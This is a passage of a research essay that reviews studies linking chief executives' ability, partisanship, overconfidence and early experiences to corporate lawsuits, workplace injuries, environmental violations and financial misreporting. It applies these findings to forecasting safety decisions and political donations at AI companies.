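Evidence that leaders matter also doesn't show which of their traits matter. Kutter tested one trait, managerial ability, measured by how efficiently a company turned its resources into revenue. A company whose leader was one standard deviation more able than average had a 23.6% chance of an offence in a given year, compared with 22.6% for the average company. The link is statistically significant and its direction is surprising, but it is too small to change a forecast much.

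A chief executive's record on one kind of offence is also a poor guide to their record on others. Those with more safety offences than expected tended to have more environmental and employment offences too, but only weakly (correlations of about 0.2). The correlation between safety and financial offences was −0.28 when Kutter compared rankings and +0.25 when he compared the estimates themselves, so even its direction is uncertain.

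The chief executive may also be the wrong person to study. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle analysed 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers, and found that the other managers mattered for company performance, but less than the chief executives did. For misleading accounts, finance chiefs seem to matter more than chief executives. In a second study in the dissertation, written with Katharina Weiß, finance chiefs accounted for 43% of the explained variation and chief executives for 27%. Someone forecasting what a company will tell investors might therefore learn more from the character of its finance chief than from that of its chief executive.

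### What gives a leader more or less room

These estimates are all averages, and a leader's influence should be larger where managers have more discretion. Founder control is one source of it. A founder who holds most of the votes can overrule the directors, so we can no longer explain the leader's apparent influence as Fee and colleagues do, by saying that the board picked a leader to carry out its own plan.

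Companies with more powerful chief executives are not always less safe. Kutter cites a 2021 study by Haga and colleagues in which companies run by their founders had more workplace injuries, while companies whose chief executive also chaired the board had fewer.

A young industry gives leaders more room because it has few settled routines. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, offer a theory of why this could magnify small differences between people. In a complicated environment, managers can't attend to everything, so they concentrate on what they already know best. A chief executive slightly better at sales than engineering may end up running a company that neglects engineering. Weak regulation has a more direct effect, since the company decides whether to take any precaution the law doesn't require.

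Competition usually narrows a leader's options, because a company that delays a product may lose customers to one that doesn't. But it can also make leaders more important. *Do CEOs matter in the long run?* lists competition among the trends that strengthened American chief executives between 1950 and 2009, when the CEO effect doubled. Both could be true if competition forces leaders to make more decisions while making cautious ones riskier for the business.

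Staff with scarce skills can limit a leader too. An engineer who could find an equally good job within a week can refuse to approve a test, and a chief executive who can't replace that engineer has to listen. This protects safety only if the engineers care about it more than the leader does.

Large investors can replace directors or withhold money, and Kutter reviews several studies of how their influence affects companies. Companies with more of their shares owned by mutual funds emitted less greenhouse gas, and workplace injuries fell after private equity firms bought companies. Lenders seem to have the opposite effect, since injuries rose as companies came close to breaching the terms of their loans. Investors' power also depends on how much the company needs their money. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore shareholders while the company can fund itself, but not if it has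 to raise new money every year.

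## Political ideology, partisanship and law-breaking

Kutter's figures suggest that chief executives affect how often their companies break safety and environmental rules. If so, the executives' politics may be part of the reason. Leaders might neglect the laws their own side cares about least, in which case ideology would predict which laws a company breaks. Or strong partisans on either side might find it easier to excuse wrongdoing, in which case partisanship would predict how often a company breaks the law overall.

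### Which companies get sued, and for what

Hutton, Jiang and Kumar (2014), in *Political Values, Culture and Corporate Litigation*, tested whether politics predicts the type of offence. They collected almost 44,000 lawsuits filed against listed American companies, excluding financial companies, in federal district courts between 1993 and 2007. They counted each lawsuit as a sign of misconduct, regardless of who won.

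The study's index of a company's political culture is based on how Republican the donations were from its top five managers, its political action committee (a fund that collects money from managers and shareholders and passes it to candidates) and the residents of its home state. Each year, a company gets two points on each of these three measures if it is in the most Republican third of companies, one if it is in the middle third and zero if it is in the least Republican third, so the index runs from 0 to 6. Companies that score 0 or 1 count as Democratic, and those that score 5 or 6 count as Republican.

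The table shows how a Republican company's chance of facing at least one lawsuit in a year differed from a Democratic company's. The last column shows that difference divided by the average chance for all companies.

| Type of lawsuit | Lawsuits | Average chance in a year | Republican minus Democratic | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment civil rights | 31,343 | 35.2% | +13.5 points | +38% |
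| Labour | 3,449 | 8.8% | +3.5 points | +40% |
| Environmental | 960 | 3.1% | +0.5 points | +16% |
| Securities | 2,927 | 4.0% | −1.5 points | −38% |
| Intellectual property | 5,050 | 12.9% | −4.0 points | −31% |

The differences reported in *Political Values, Culture, and Corporate Litigation* are almost certainly percentage points, although the paper writes them as "%". A relative increase of 0.5% would raise Republican companies' chance of facing an environmental suit only from 3.1% to about 3.12%, which means at most five extra cases among the 960 such lawsuits in the sample. That effect would be too small to detect, and the paper calls its effects economically significant.

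The pattern fits the two parties' priorities. Democratic companies faced fewer lawsuits over equal rights, labour rights and the environment, all of which Democrats stress, while Republican companies faced fewer over patents and fraud against investors, in line with Republicans' emphasis on property rights and market discipline.

Taxes do not fit this explanation well. The University of Georgia's *Study finds firms' tax rates are tied to CEOs' politics* describes a study of more than 10,000 senior managers, in which those who leaned Republican were less likely to use risky tax strategies, even though Republicans tend to dislike taxes more. The researchers attribute this to Republican chief executives taking fewer risks. That could also explain why Republican companies faced fewer securities suits, but not why they faced more environmental ones.

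Lawsuits are also an imperfect record of misconduct. Companies settled about 39% of these cases and lost only 3%, while courts dismissed about 32%. Hutton and colleagues got similar results when they counted only cases the company had settled or lost. Republican companies had about 46% more assets on average, and a large employer has more people who might sue it. But the pattern remained when the researchers left out the largest companies.

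A harder problem is that the data cover only federal courts. Some Democratic states have strong employment laws, and workers there may do better to sue in state court. Companies in those states would then appear to treat their workers better than they do.

### The company, the state or the chief executive

The index is a poor measure of a chief executive's politics. It correlates at 0.64 with donations by the top five managers, of whom the chief executive is only one, and almost as strongly, at 0.61, with donations by residents of the company's headquarters state. The two sets of donations correlate with each other at only 0.16. A company with a firmly Democratic management team, a Republican political action committee and headquarters in a Republican state would score 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 and count as moderate.

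Hutton and colleagues used instrumental variables to test whether political culture causes lawsuits. An instrument influences the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Their two instruments, used separately, were the level of education and the rate of gun ownership in a company's home state in the early 1990s. A lawsuit against a company can't change how many people in the state own guns, so this addresses reverse causation. Political culture still predicted lawsuits with either instrument.

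The requirement that the instrument have no other effect is much harder to meet. States with many graduates attract software and drug companies, which get into patent lawsuits whatever their managers' politics. Better-educated workers may also be more aware of their rights. Hutton and colleagues controlled for how often each industry gets sued, but industry categories are broad, and the same one may include both a drug laboratory and a cough syrup bottling plant.

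They also used union membership as an instrument. The results held for civil rights, labour and intellectual property, but not for the environment or securities. They attribute the exceptions to unions being concentrated in older industries, which often hire Republican managers. This explanation is plausible, but education is also tied to industry.

Both main instruments also vary only between states, so they cannot separate a chief executive's politics from those of other people in the state. The study's better evidence about leaders comes from comparing companies. The link between political culture and lawsuits was weaker where the chief executive had a law degree and somewhat stronger where directors owned few shares. For labour, securities and intellectual property suits, it was also stronger where the chief executive chaired the board. This fits the idea that leaders' values matter more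 when nobody checks them. But the link was no stronger in companies with less independent boards, and splitting a sample in enough ways will produce some differences by chance.

### Partisans on both sides

Fewer and Tarakci (2025), in *CEO Political Partisanship and Corporate Misconduct*, studied the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies from 2010 to 2018 and found more misconduct at companies whose leaders were stronger partisans. They argue that identifying strongly with a political group might encourage misconduct, but that liberal and conservative values themselves do not.

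According to Radical Compliance's *Does Partisanship Breed Misconduct?*, misconduct meant a federal, state or local enforcement action that ended in a penalty of at least $5,000, the same threshold Kutter used. Of the companies studied, 365 received at least one such penalty, and the median among those was four. Companies with the most partisan chief executives were "nearly 50 percent more likely" to engage in misconduct than those with less partisan ones, whichever side the leader favoured.

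In Kutter's sample, the average company had a 22.6% chance of an offence in a given year. A 50% increase would raise that to 34%, or to about 30% if the figure refers to odds, as results of this kind often do. The 50% figure is for the most partisan leaders, so the difference between companies run by two chief executives picked at random would usually be smaller.

Fewer and Tarakci propose that strong partisans excuse misconduct because they fail to see the harm from the victims' point of view and regard themselves and their companies as morally superior. A partisan chief executive who learns that a plant has exceeded its pollution limit might think little about the people downstream and remind himself that his company does more good than its critics. To test this, the researchers counted words such as "I", "mine", "noble" and "righteous" in chief executives' remarks on earnings calls. Leaders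 who used more of these words ran companies with more misconduct.

This is weak evidence for the proposed mechanism, because self-referring language did not agree with any of the other measures in Hill and colleagues' comparison. Partisanship might also be a symptom of self-importance, which could separately make people more willing to break rules. Radical Compliance interprets the result this way, attributing both partisanship and rule-breaking to a lack of humility.

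Enforcement may itself be partisan. Simon Business School's *Partisan regulatory actions* describes evidence that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, investigates companies more when their politics differ from its own. Gormley, Kaviani and Maleki, in *When do Judges Throw the Book at Companies?*, found that judges appointed by Republican presidents imposed fines 11.5 times as large as Democratic appointees did for hiring illegal immigrants. For pollution, Democratic appointees imposed fines 2.4 times as large as Republican appointees did.

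A Democrat was president for seven of the nine years that Fewer and Tarakci studied, and most strongly partisan chief executives are Republicans. If officials scrutinized companies with Republican leaders more closely, companies with partisan leaders would receive more penalties even if they behaved no worse than others. Bias at the SEC alone could not explain much, because few corporate penalties are for financial violations. A similar bias among factory and mine inspectors would matter more.

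The two main studies also seem to disagree about whether the direction of a company's politics matters. This may be partly because they count different things. If Republican leaders' companies committed two more labour offences and two fewer financial ones than Democratic leaders' companies, ideology would predict each type of offence but not the total. Strong partisanship could then raise the total on both sides, while ideology determined which laws a company broke.

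That can't be the full explanation. Jiao and Ren note in *Blue versus red* that Hutton and colleagues found more lawsuits overall against Republican-leaning companies. But over 70% of those lawsuits are civil rights cases, while workplace safety offences, which Hutton and colleagues did not study, dominate the penalty records Kutter used.

### Donations that follow misconduct

Both studies treat donations as a sign of what leaders already believed. Wenjiao Cao and three colleagues suspected that some chief executives donate because they are in trouble. For companies that the SEC later found to have misreported their accounts, they compared the chief executives' donations in the years of misreporting with those in the two years before and after (*Are CEO Political Donations Linked to the Risk of SEC Enforcement Actions?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog).

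Donations were 88.9% higher in the misconduct years, with a jump in the first year. Most of the extra money went to candidates for the House of Representatives, who face re-election every two years, and some went to Senate candidates. The researchers detected no increase in donations to presidential candidates or political action committees. Chief executives who gave more were also less likely to face a lawsuit from the SEC. This pattern looks more like an attempt to buy protection than an expression of political belief.

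Using only donations made before the penalty may not rule out reverse causation. The SEC often acts years after the misreporting begins, so those donations may still be a response to the offence. A researcher would have to use donations from before the misconduct, or better, from before the person became chief executive.

Whether this undermines Fewer and Tarakci's result depends on where the extra money goes, because the partisanship score depends on how donations are split between the parties, not on their total. A leader who normally gives $10,000 to each party has a score of zero. An 88.9% increase adds about $17,800. If all of it goes to one party, the score rises to 0.47, and the leader looks like a partisan because of the misconduct. If the leader splits it evenly, the score stays at zero. If a leader who normally gives $20,000 to Republicans alone sends the extra money to Democrats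 on an important committee, the score falls from 1 to 0.06. People who want protection have reason to give to whoever holds power, so the increase could weaken the measured link between partisanship and misconduct as easily as create it.

Reverse causation of this kind also requires leaders to know about the offence. Executives know when they are falsifying accounts, but they usually don't know that a refinery is about to explode. The finding is therefore a good reason to doubt any link between donations and accounting fraud, but only a weak reason to doubt one between partisanship and accidents.

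Donations can also distort the record of penalties. According to *Negation of Sanctions*, political contributions are associated with lighter civil and criminal sanctions for fraudulent executives and help shift penalties from managers to the company. A study of penalties against companies could therefore show more misconduct under generous donors partly because other executives were penalized personally, instead of their companies.

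### Boards, culture and disclosure

Directors' politics may affect whether a chief executive keeps their job after misconduct. *Political ideology of the board and CEO dismissal following financial misconduct* (Park, Boeker and Gomulya, 2020) found that conservative boards dismissed their chief executives more often than liberal boards did. Science 2.0's *After misconduct conservative boards 3x more likely to dismiss CEOs* reports a ratio of three to one, in 276 cases. The proposed explanation is partly that conservatives tend to blame the person for bad conduct, while liberals look more to the circumstances.

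The comparison could mislead because it covers only companies where misconduct had already occurred. If conservative boards prevent most minor offences, the remaining offences will be more serious on average, and more of the chief executives will deserve dismissal. Park and colleagues tried to correct for this selection. Their result agrees with the lower rate of securities suits at Republican companies, but it concerns financial offences, and a board that dismisses a chief executive over false accounts might be more lenient about a skipped safety test.

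Jiao and Ren studied corporate culture at 2,424 large and mid-sized American companies from 2001 to 2018. Companies whose top managers leaned Democratic scored higher on integrity, teamwork, innovation, respect and quality. The gap was smaller at companies where shareholders could remove managers more easily.

The culture scores come from software that analyses the language of earnings calls. Most speakers on those calls are the executives whose donations the study measures, so the scores may show only that Democratic executives talk more about respect and teamwork. The integrity score is the hardest to accept, because Hutton and colleagues found that Democratic companies faced more lawsuits for securities fraud. Safety is not one of the five values, although quality is fairly close to it.

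The evidence on disclosure is even narrower. Cohen and colleagues used a published transparency index for 2015 to 2017 and found that companies with Republican chief executives told investors less about their political spending. Jiao and Ren describe these companies as "less transparent to investors", which overstates the finding. The parties disagree about whether companies should reveal their political spending, so a chief executive could oppose such disclosure on principle and still report every failed safety test.

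### What kind of offence is a neglected AI risk?

Suppose an AI company releases a model despite test results suggesting that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Pollution is the closest match among the offences in Hutton and colleagues' study, because the company keeps the profit from an early release while people who never bought the product bear most of the harm. If the company also hides the test results from its investors, the concealment resembles securities fraud.

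On this analogy, a Republican-leaning AI company would take slightly more risks with the public than a Democratic-leaning one but be more honest with its investors. Knowing this would help a forecaster little, because the difference in environmental lawsuits is half a percentage point, or one extra company sued for every 200 observed for a year. At that rate, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet together would have one extra case in almost 29 years.

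The analogy also leaves out why politics might predict pollution. The parties have disagreed about environmental rules for decades, so a donation to one of them is some evidence of the donor's view of those rules. AI, by contrast, divides people within each party. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that some Republican candidates have broken with President Trump to call for stricter controls on AI.

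The broader values associated with each party also don't clearly predict how a leader will handle safety risk. Jiao and Ren cite psychological research in which conservatives were more averse to uncertainty and more sensitive to possible losses, which should make them wary of a powerful new technology. But the Republican platform includes deregulation. Liberals in the same research were more comfortable with change, while the Democratic platform includes stronger protection for workers, consumers and the environment. A conservative chief executive might therefore test a model for months but oppose any law requiring such testing, while a liberal one might support the law but release the model sooner.

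Fewer and Tarakci's idea applies more easily to AI companies because it doesn't depend on what the parties think about AI. If seeing themselves as moral helps leaders excuse harm, it could do so even where party politics plays no part. An AI leader who believes that less scrupulous rivals will otherwise win has an excuse for releasing a model early, and political donations would not reveal that belief.

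### What AI leaders have given

AI leaders and companies have become large political donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors, including Altman, gave more than $180 million to the industry's political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates.

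Musk is the largest donor and the easiest to classify. Between July and mid-October 2026, he gave at least $276 million to help Republicans in the midterms (Shultz, 2026, *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*). Both theories would predict trouble at his companies, one because he is a strong partisan and the other because his money goes to Republicans.

Altman has courted both parties. He gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund. According to the Brennan Center, he also reportedly hosted a fundraiser in March 2025 for Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who has proposed rules for AI.

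Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given far more. He and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump (Field, 2026, *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor*). They also gave $25 million that year to Leading the Future, the bipartisan group that favours light regulation.

Leading the Future had announced that the couple would give another $25 million in 2026, but the money never arrived. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" about how much the group had distracted them, and that he had no plans to give more. The message became public at the end of September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Employees had criticised the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, and in July some of them said they would pool more than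 $200,000 for a rival super PAC. OpenAI said that the donations were personal and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, an opposing bipartisan super PAC, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an allied group that campaigns for AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Meta has funded super PACs to influence AI policy in Texas and California. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta and Google have backed another super PAC that focuses on California's legislature.

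The standard scores are a poor measure of these donations. If Leading the Future and Public First each split their money equally between the parties, someone who gave only to the first group would get the same score as someone who gave only to the second, even though the groups want opposite things for AI.

If the Brockmans are treated as one donor, Brockman's refusal to give more to Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict regulation, raises their partisanship score. They gave $37.5 million to Republicans ($25 million to MAGA Inc. and half of the $25 million to Leading the Future) and $12.5 million to Democrats (the other half), for a score of 0.5. If they had made the second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, the totals would have been $50 million and $25 million, and the score would have been 0.33.

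Executives may also make some of these donations to gain political access. Cao and colleagues found that chief executives gave more when they needed allies in Washington, and AI companies now need them badly. Shultz describes Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, as both the company's link to the White House and a new donor to Republican causes. His donations might reflect a change in his views, but anyone with that job would have reason to donate, whatever he thought about safety.

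Brockman's donations were a poor guide to OpenAI's policy even while he was making them. The first $25 million, which went to Leading the Future in 2025, would have led a forecaster to expect the company to oppose regulation. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill requiring independent audits. Researchers at the company say they helped bring about the change. People close to the AI companies also say that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

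## Overconfident leaders and accidents

Overconfidence is more obviously connected to safety than party politics is, because a leader who underestimates the chance of an accident sees less reason to spend money or time preventing one. Workplace safety is the closest test of this in ordinary industry, since managers regularly weigh output against a small chance of serious harm. Two studies of American companies have tested the connection and reached opposite conclusions.

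### Heavier workloads and more injuries

In *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023) found higher injury rates at companies with overconfident chief executives, which they attributed to heavier workloads and a weaker safety culture. The link was stronger where headquarters made more of the decisions, as one would expect if the leader's temperament were responsible. It was also stronger where more employees left each year, perhaps because new workers are more likely to be hurt when work is rushed. It was weaker at companies with strong unions or effective corporate governance.

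Chen and colleagues' injury rates come from individual factories, warehouses and other sites that reported to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. *Leading safely* (Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues, 2025) reports that OSHA collected data from about 80,000 sites a year, changed its reporting standards in 2002 and lost funding for the programme in 2012. Comparable records therefore exist only for 2002 to 2011, probably the years Chen and colleagues studied.

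Other research supports the idea that hurrying employees leads to injuries. *Better safe than sorry* (Qian, Balaji and colleagues, 2024) compared chief executives who focus on making gains with those who focus on avoiding losses and harm. In S&P 500 companies from 2002 to 2011, those with gain-focused leaders had more injured employees, which the researchers attribute to aggressive workloads. The effect was larger when business conditions offered more room to grow. Overconfidence and a focus on gains both give a leader reasons to push for speed, but they are different traits, because a leader can judge the odds correctly and still care more about gains than losses.

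Pressure from investors may also raise injury rates, whatever the leader is like. ISHN's *Study*, an article in a safety trade magazine, describes research in which companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts had about 12% higher injury rates than other companies.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026) reviews 80 studies and also links overconfidence to more injuries. This adds less support than it seems to because the reviewers did not assess the studies' quality and searched only for academic articles, so they could easily have missed an unpublished paper with the opposite result.

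### More investment and fewer accidents

In a paper last revised in September 2021, Banerjee and colleagues start from the fact that overconfident leaders overestimate what investments will earn. These leaders therefore replace machinery and fund research that other chief executives would consider too expensive. New machines tend to fail less often and have better safety features, so workers may benefit even if the leader was thinking only about profit.

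The researchers used 20,705 annual observations of companies between 1994 and 2015. They compared companies in the same industry and year, and controlled for size, debt, share performance and the chief executive's age, tenure and pay. They report that companies with overconfident leaders had 2.4% fewer accidents. The reduction was 4.4% in accident-prone industries, with no clear difference in other industries.

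The 2.4% figure is misleadingly small. Most companies have no accidents in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers analysed:

ln(1 + number of accidents)

Going from no accidents to one raises this quantity from 0 to 0.69. The measured difference of 0.024 therefore corresponds to about 3.5 fewer accidents per 100 company-years (0.024 ÷ 0.69) at companies with overconfident leaders, if each avoided accident took a company from one accident in a year to none. The average was about 29, so this is a reduction of about 12%. The researchers also used a model designed for counts, and that estimate implies 55% fewer accidents. The estimates probably differ because a few companies have a large share of all the accidents, and the two methods give those companies different weight. Both methods find fewer accidents under overconfident leaders, but the size of the reduction is very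 uncertain.

Banerjee and colleagues expected the benefit to be greatest in companies short of cash, because cautious leaders would cut investment and overconfident ones would keep investing. They reported a reduction of 2.9% in those companies and close to zero in the rest, but their definition of "short of cash" is broad and covers every company outside the top quarter for free cash flow. The reduction was 3.6% for companies with weaker credit ratings and 2.6% for those with stronger ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's introduction gives much larger effects of 14 and 19 percentage points for the two groups, but its tables do not support them.

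The investment explanation also has a problem, because the 2.4% estimate already controls for the share of revenue each company spent on research and on equipment. Differences in that share therefore cannot explain the estimate, though overconfident leaders might still spend the money differently or have spent more in earlier years. Companies that spent more on research had fewer accidents, but those that spent more on equipment had more. The equipment result may only mean that these companies own more equipment that can go wrong, but it does not suggest that new machines were preventing accidents.

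Reverse causation is another concern. The researchers identify overconfident leaders mainly by their unexercised options, but that label depends on the share price, which accidents can lower. Companies with more accidents had lower market values over the next two years. However, the result held when the researchers used press descriptions of the leaders instead. If Chen and colleagues also relied on options, this bias would have made the overconfident leaders in their study look safer than they were, which makes their finding of more injuries harder to dismiss.

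A change of chief executive should provide a better test. Banerjee and colleagues report that replacing a leader who was not overconfident with an overconfident one reduced accidents by about 6%. But they compared the number of accidents at companies that made this change with the number at companies that did not. They did not measure whether accidents fell at a company after its new leader arrived, and boards may have hired overconfident leaders at companies that were already safe.

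### After Sarbanes-Oxley

In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the stock exchanges began to require that most of a company's directors be independent of its management. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2014), in *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, found that overconfident chief executives cut their investment and took fewer risks after these changes. If their investment had been preventing accidents, it should have prevented fewer after the cuts.

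The effect after the law differed by industry. In accident-prone industries, the reduction in accidents was about 3.8%, not much below the 4.4% for the whole period. In other industries, companies with overconfident leaders had slightly more accidents than their competitors after 2002, by about 0.8%. The "accident-prone" category is broad, covering 60% of the observations. It includes business services, where the standard American industry codes put software companies.

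These results partly reconcile the two studies, because Chen and colleagues' injury records probably all come from after the law. Overconfident leaders may have cut back on new equipment while continuing to overwork their staff. But timing can't fully explain the difference, because Banerjee and colleagues still found fewer accidents after 2002 in the industries where accidents matter most.

### Two kinds of accident

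The studies differ in several other ways.

| | Chen and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result under overconfident leaders | More injuries | Fewer accidents |
| What they measured | Injury rates at individual sites | Accidents per company |
| Years | Probably 2002–2011 | 1994–2015 |
| Proposed reason | Workload and safety culture | Investment in equipment and research |
| Effect of strong unions | Less harm | No benefit |
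| Effect of closer oversight | Less harm | Less benefit |

The most important difference is probably what counts as an accident. Banerjee and colleagues credit their data only to a "right to knowledge act", which most likely refers to the Right-to-Know Network, a website that published reports of chemical spills, fires, explosions, oil spills and transport accidents involving chemicals. If so, a warehouse worker's back injury would appear only in Chen and colleagues' data, and a leaking tank that hurt nobody would appear only in Banerjee and colleagues' data.

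A company can reduce leaks while injuries increase, or the reverse. Suppose that a chemical plant has four leaks and 30 injured workers a year. A new chief executive, convinced that demand is about to double, replaces the valves and speeds up the production lines. Leaks fall by 50%, to two, but injuries rise by 20%, to 36, because people are rushing. Whether a researcher finds that the plant has become safer or more dangerous depends on which of the two they count. BP made the mistake of relying on injury rates before the Texas City explosion.

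The studies could both be right if overconfidence helps when safety comes with an investment the leader wants anyway, but does harm when safety requires the company to slow down. For example, a leader who expects a new plant to be very profitable will spend too much on it, and the workers get modern equipment. The same leader sees little reason to stop production over an unlikely accident. Neither study tests this explanation directly, which would require data on spills, injuries, investment and workloads for the same companies in the same years.

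The results on unions fit the idea that both effects come from the leader. Chen and colleagues found that strong unions reduced the harm from overconfidence, while Banerjee and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared in the most unionised quarter of their sample. If unions secure a certain level of safety whoever is in charge, a leader's temperament has less effect in either direction.

The harm from rushing seems better supported than the investment explanation, which conflicts with some of Banerjee and colleagues' own estimates. Qian and colleagues found a similar workload effect when they studied a different trait. But they used the same OSHA records as Chen and colleagues, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be with separate data.

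Researchers have also tested many other traits against those records. Zhang and colleagues found that companies run by chief executives with experience across many jobs and industries had injury rates 12.7% lower than companies run by specialists. They cite a 2024 study in which leaders who seemed greedy ran safer workplaces, supposedly because accidents threaten a leader's money and reputation. With so many traits tested on one decade of data, some will correlate with injuries by chance.

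### Lawsuits and pollution

Rayfield and Unsal studied complaints to the federal labour board from 2000 to 2014 and found fewer employee lawsuits at companies with overconfident chief executives. Their explanation, which resembles Banerjee and colleagues', is that lawsuits reduce a company's investment, so leaders who are eager to invest have a reason to stay on good terms with employees.

This is weak evidence about safety. The labour board deals mainly with union organising and bargaining, so a company can have a clean record there and still run dangerous machinery. Employees might also file few complaints because they are afraid to. If lawsuits hurt investment, they may also lower the share price, which would again make a leader less likely to qualify as overconfident.

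*CFO overconfidence, environmental violations, and firm performance* (Andrikopoulos, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) found that companies with overconfident finance chiefs were more likely to break environmental rules, and that the violations hurt the companies' long-term performance. The effect was weaker in states whose laws require companies to consider the interests of employees, customers and local communities as well as shareholders.

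Heriot-Watt University's *Overconfidence in finance bosses leads to environmental rule-breaking* describes a study of nearly 600 American companies from 2006 to 2022. Air transport and petroleum companies violated environmental rules about 62% of the time, compared with 10.6% for technology and telecoms companies. The researchers controlled for industry, but the gap is so large that a forecaster who could know only a company's industry or its finance chief's temperament should probably choose the industry.

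This result is hard to reconcile with Banerjee and colleagues' argument, because many chemical spills are also environmental violations. The difference between a chief executive's job and a finance chief's may explain some of the conflict. A chief executive can approve a new plant out of enthusiasm, while a finance chief decides whether to pay for a filter whose main benefit is avoiding a fine. An overconfident finance chief may think the fine unlikely and not buy the filter. The researchers themselves attribute the result to short-term thinking, which they say overconfidence encourages. Banerjee and colleagues' argument requires nearly the reverse, that overconfident leaders keep investing for the long term when others would stop.

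### Leaders who lived through disasters

A leader's childhood may also affect how safe a company's workplaces are. Michel Magnan and two colleagues studied more than 500 chief executives of large American companies between 2002 and 2011. Those who had lived through a severe natural disaster as children ran companies with almost 24% fewer injuries, according to Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces*.

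The researchers identified where each leader had lived between the ages of 5 and 15, then looked up the damage from floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters in those counties. They counted a leader as exposed if the damage was in the top tenth, according to their article in Claims Journal. They measured injuries and illnesses per hour worked, so longer shifts alone would not make a company look more dangerous.

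If the top tenth refers to the leaders in the sample, the exposed group contains only about 50 people, and a few unusually safe companies could account for much of the 24%. County records also don't show whether a particular child's house flooded or stayed dry. This imprecision usually makes a real effect look smaller, but it makes the proposed psychological explanation harder to check. Disasters are concentrated in certain regions, and people who grew up there may differ in other ways.

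The researchers propose that early hardship makes people more concerned about others. Their tests suggested that a general dislike of risk did not explain the effect. The effect was strongest where the chief executive had more power over the board, unions were weaker and the company was under pressure to meet profit targets. This fits the theory of managerial discretion, since leaders' values should matter more where they can act on them and where protecting workers is costly.

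These leaders' companies were also more likely to invest in health and safety programmes and to reduce excessive workloads, so spending on safety went together with slowing down. If the explanation that reconciles the two overconfidence studies is right, overconfident leaders are more willing to spend on safety than to slow down. How closely the two go together may therefore depend on why a leader spends money on safety.

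Power does not seem to make leaders careless. Hanken's *Doctoral thesis* describes research by Fredrik Huhtamäki, who found that injuries and illnesses fell as chief executives became more powerful. He calls Elon Musk, one of the current AI leaders, and Jeff Bezos unrepresentative of powerful chief executives in this respect. Zhang and colleagues likewise contrast their finding that leaders with broad experience run safer companies with the scrutiny of SpaceX's safety record under Musk.

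### Research budgets and release dates

If overconfidence encourages investment and discourages delay, it could lead the head of an AI company to spend more on safety research but be less willing to postpone a release. In the earlier example of a product launch, a delay costs $50 million and would avoid an expected harm of $100 million, but an overconfident leader puts the harm at only $30 million and releases the product. Suppose the company could also spend $100 million on research into making its models follow instructions reliably. The research would add $80 million to the value of its products, but the leader expects it to add $150 million and therefore funds it.

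The overconfident leader funds the safety research but refuses the delay. A leader with accurate estimates who considered only the commercial return would do the opposite. Someone who compared the two companies' safety budgets would wrongly conclude that the overconfident leader's company is more willing to wait.

A forecaster should therefore track spending and delay separately. The size of a safety team and its share of the computing budget are evidence about spending. Evidence about delay includes workload, how long testers had with the finished model, and whether the company postponed a release when they asked for more time. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a well-funded team could still miss a serious fault if it had three days to do three weeks of testing.

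The safety benefit of investment may also be weaker in AI. A factory owner who invests out of greed can still make workers safer, because a new valve is usually safer than the one it replaces. A new AI model is usually more capable than the last one, and some of its new capabilities may be dangerous. Spending on bigger models would therefore not bring the same benefit, and the money would have to go to research or equipment that makes the models safer. The pressure to hurry would exist wherever the money went. Qian and colleagues found that growth opportunities strengthen the effect of gain-focused leaders, which suggests that this pressure would be worse during a boom.

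Overconfidence could still help safety if the boom ended. A cautious leader who was short of money might cut safety research that had no immediate return, while an overconfident one might keep funding it because they expected growth to resume. In that case, a more independent board might insist on postponing a risky release, as Chen and colleagues' governance results would suggest, but it might also cut safety research that only the chief executive believed would pay for itself.

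## Overconfident leaders and what companies say about risk

A leader who underestimates a danger will probably also understate it in public, and may sincerely believe what they say. Companies' financial accounts are useful for studying how such honest mistakes differ from deceit, because regulators can later reconstruct the true figures and compare them with what executives reported.

### From optimism to false accounts

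In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, Schrand and Zechman (2012) examined 49 American companies that the SEC had sanctioned over their accounts between 1996 and 2003. They read every enforcement document on each company to find out why its executives had misstated earnings.

In 13 cases, about a quarter, the main motive was personal gain through insider trading or higher pay, and the SEC made at least one executive hand back money. Schrand and Zechman class these cases, such as Enron and Tyco, as frauds. In the other 36 cases, executives mostly wanted to meet a target, such as an internal budget or a Wall Street forecast.

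Executives in those 36 cases also ended up falsifying accounts on purpose, but Schrand and Zechman argue that they started out optimistic. The first misstatement might have been an honest estimate that turned out too high, or a small exaggeration by a manager who expected next year's profits to cover it. When the profits didn't arrive, the manager had to admit the earlier overstatement or report a bigger one.

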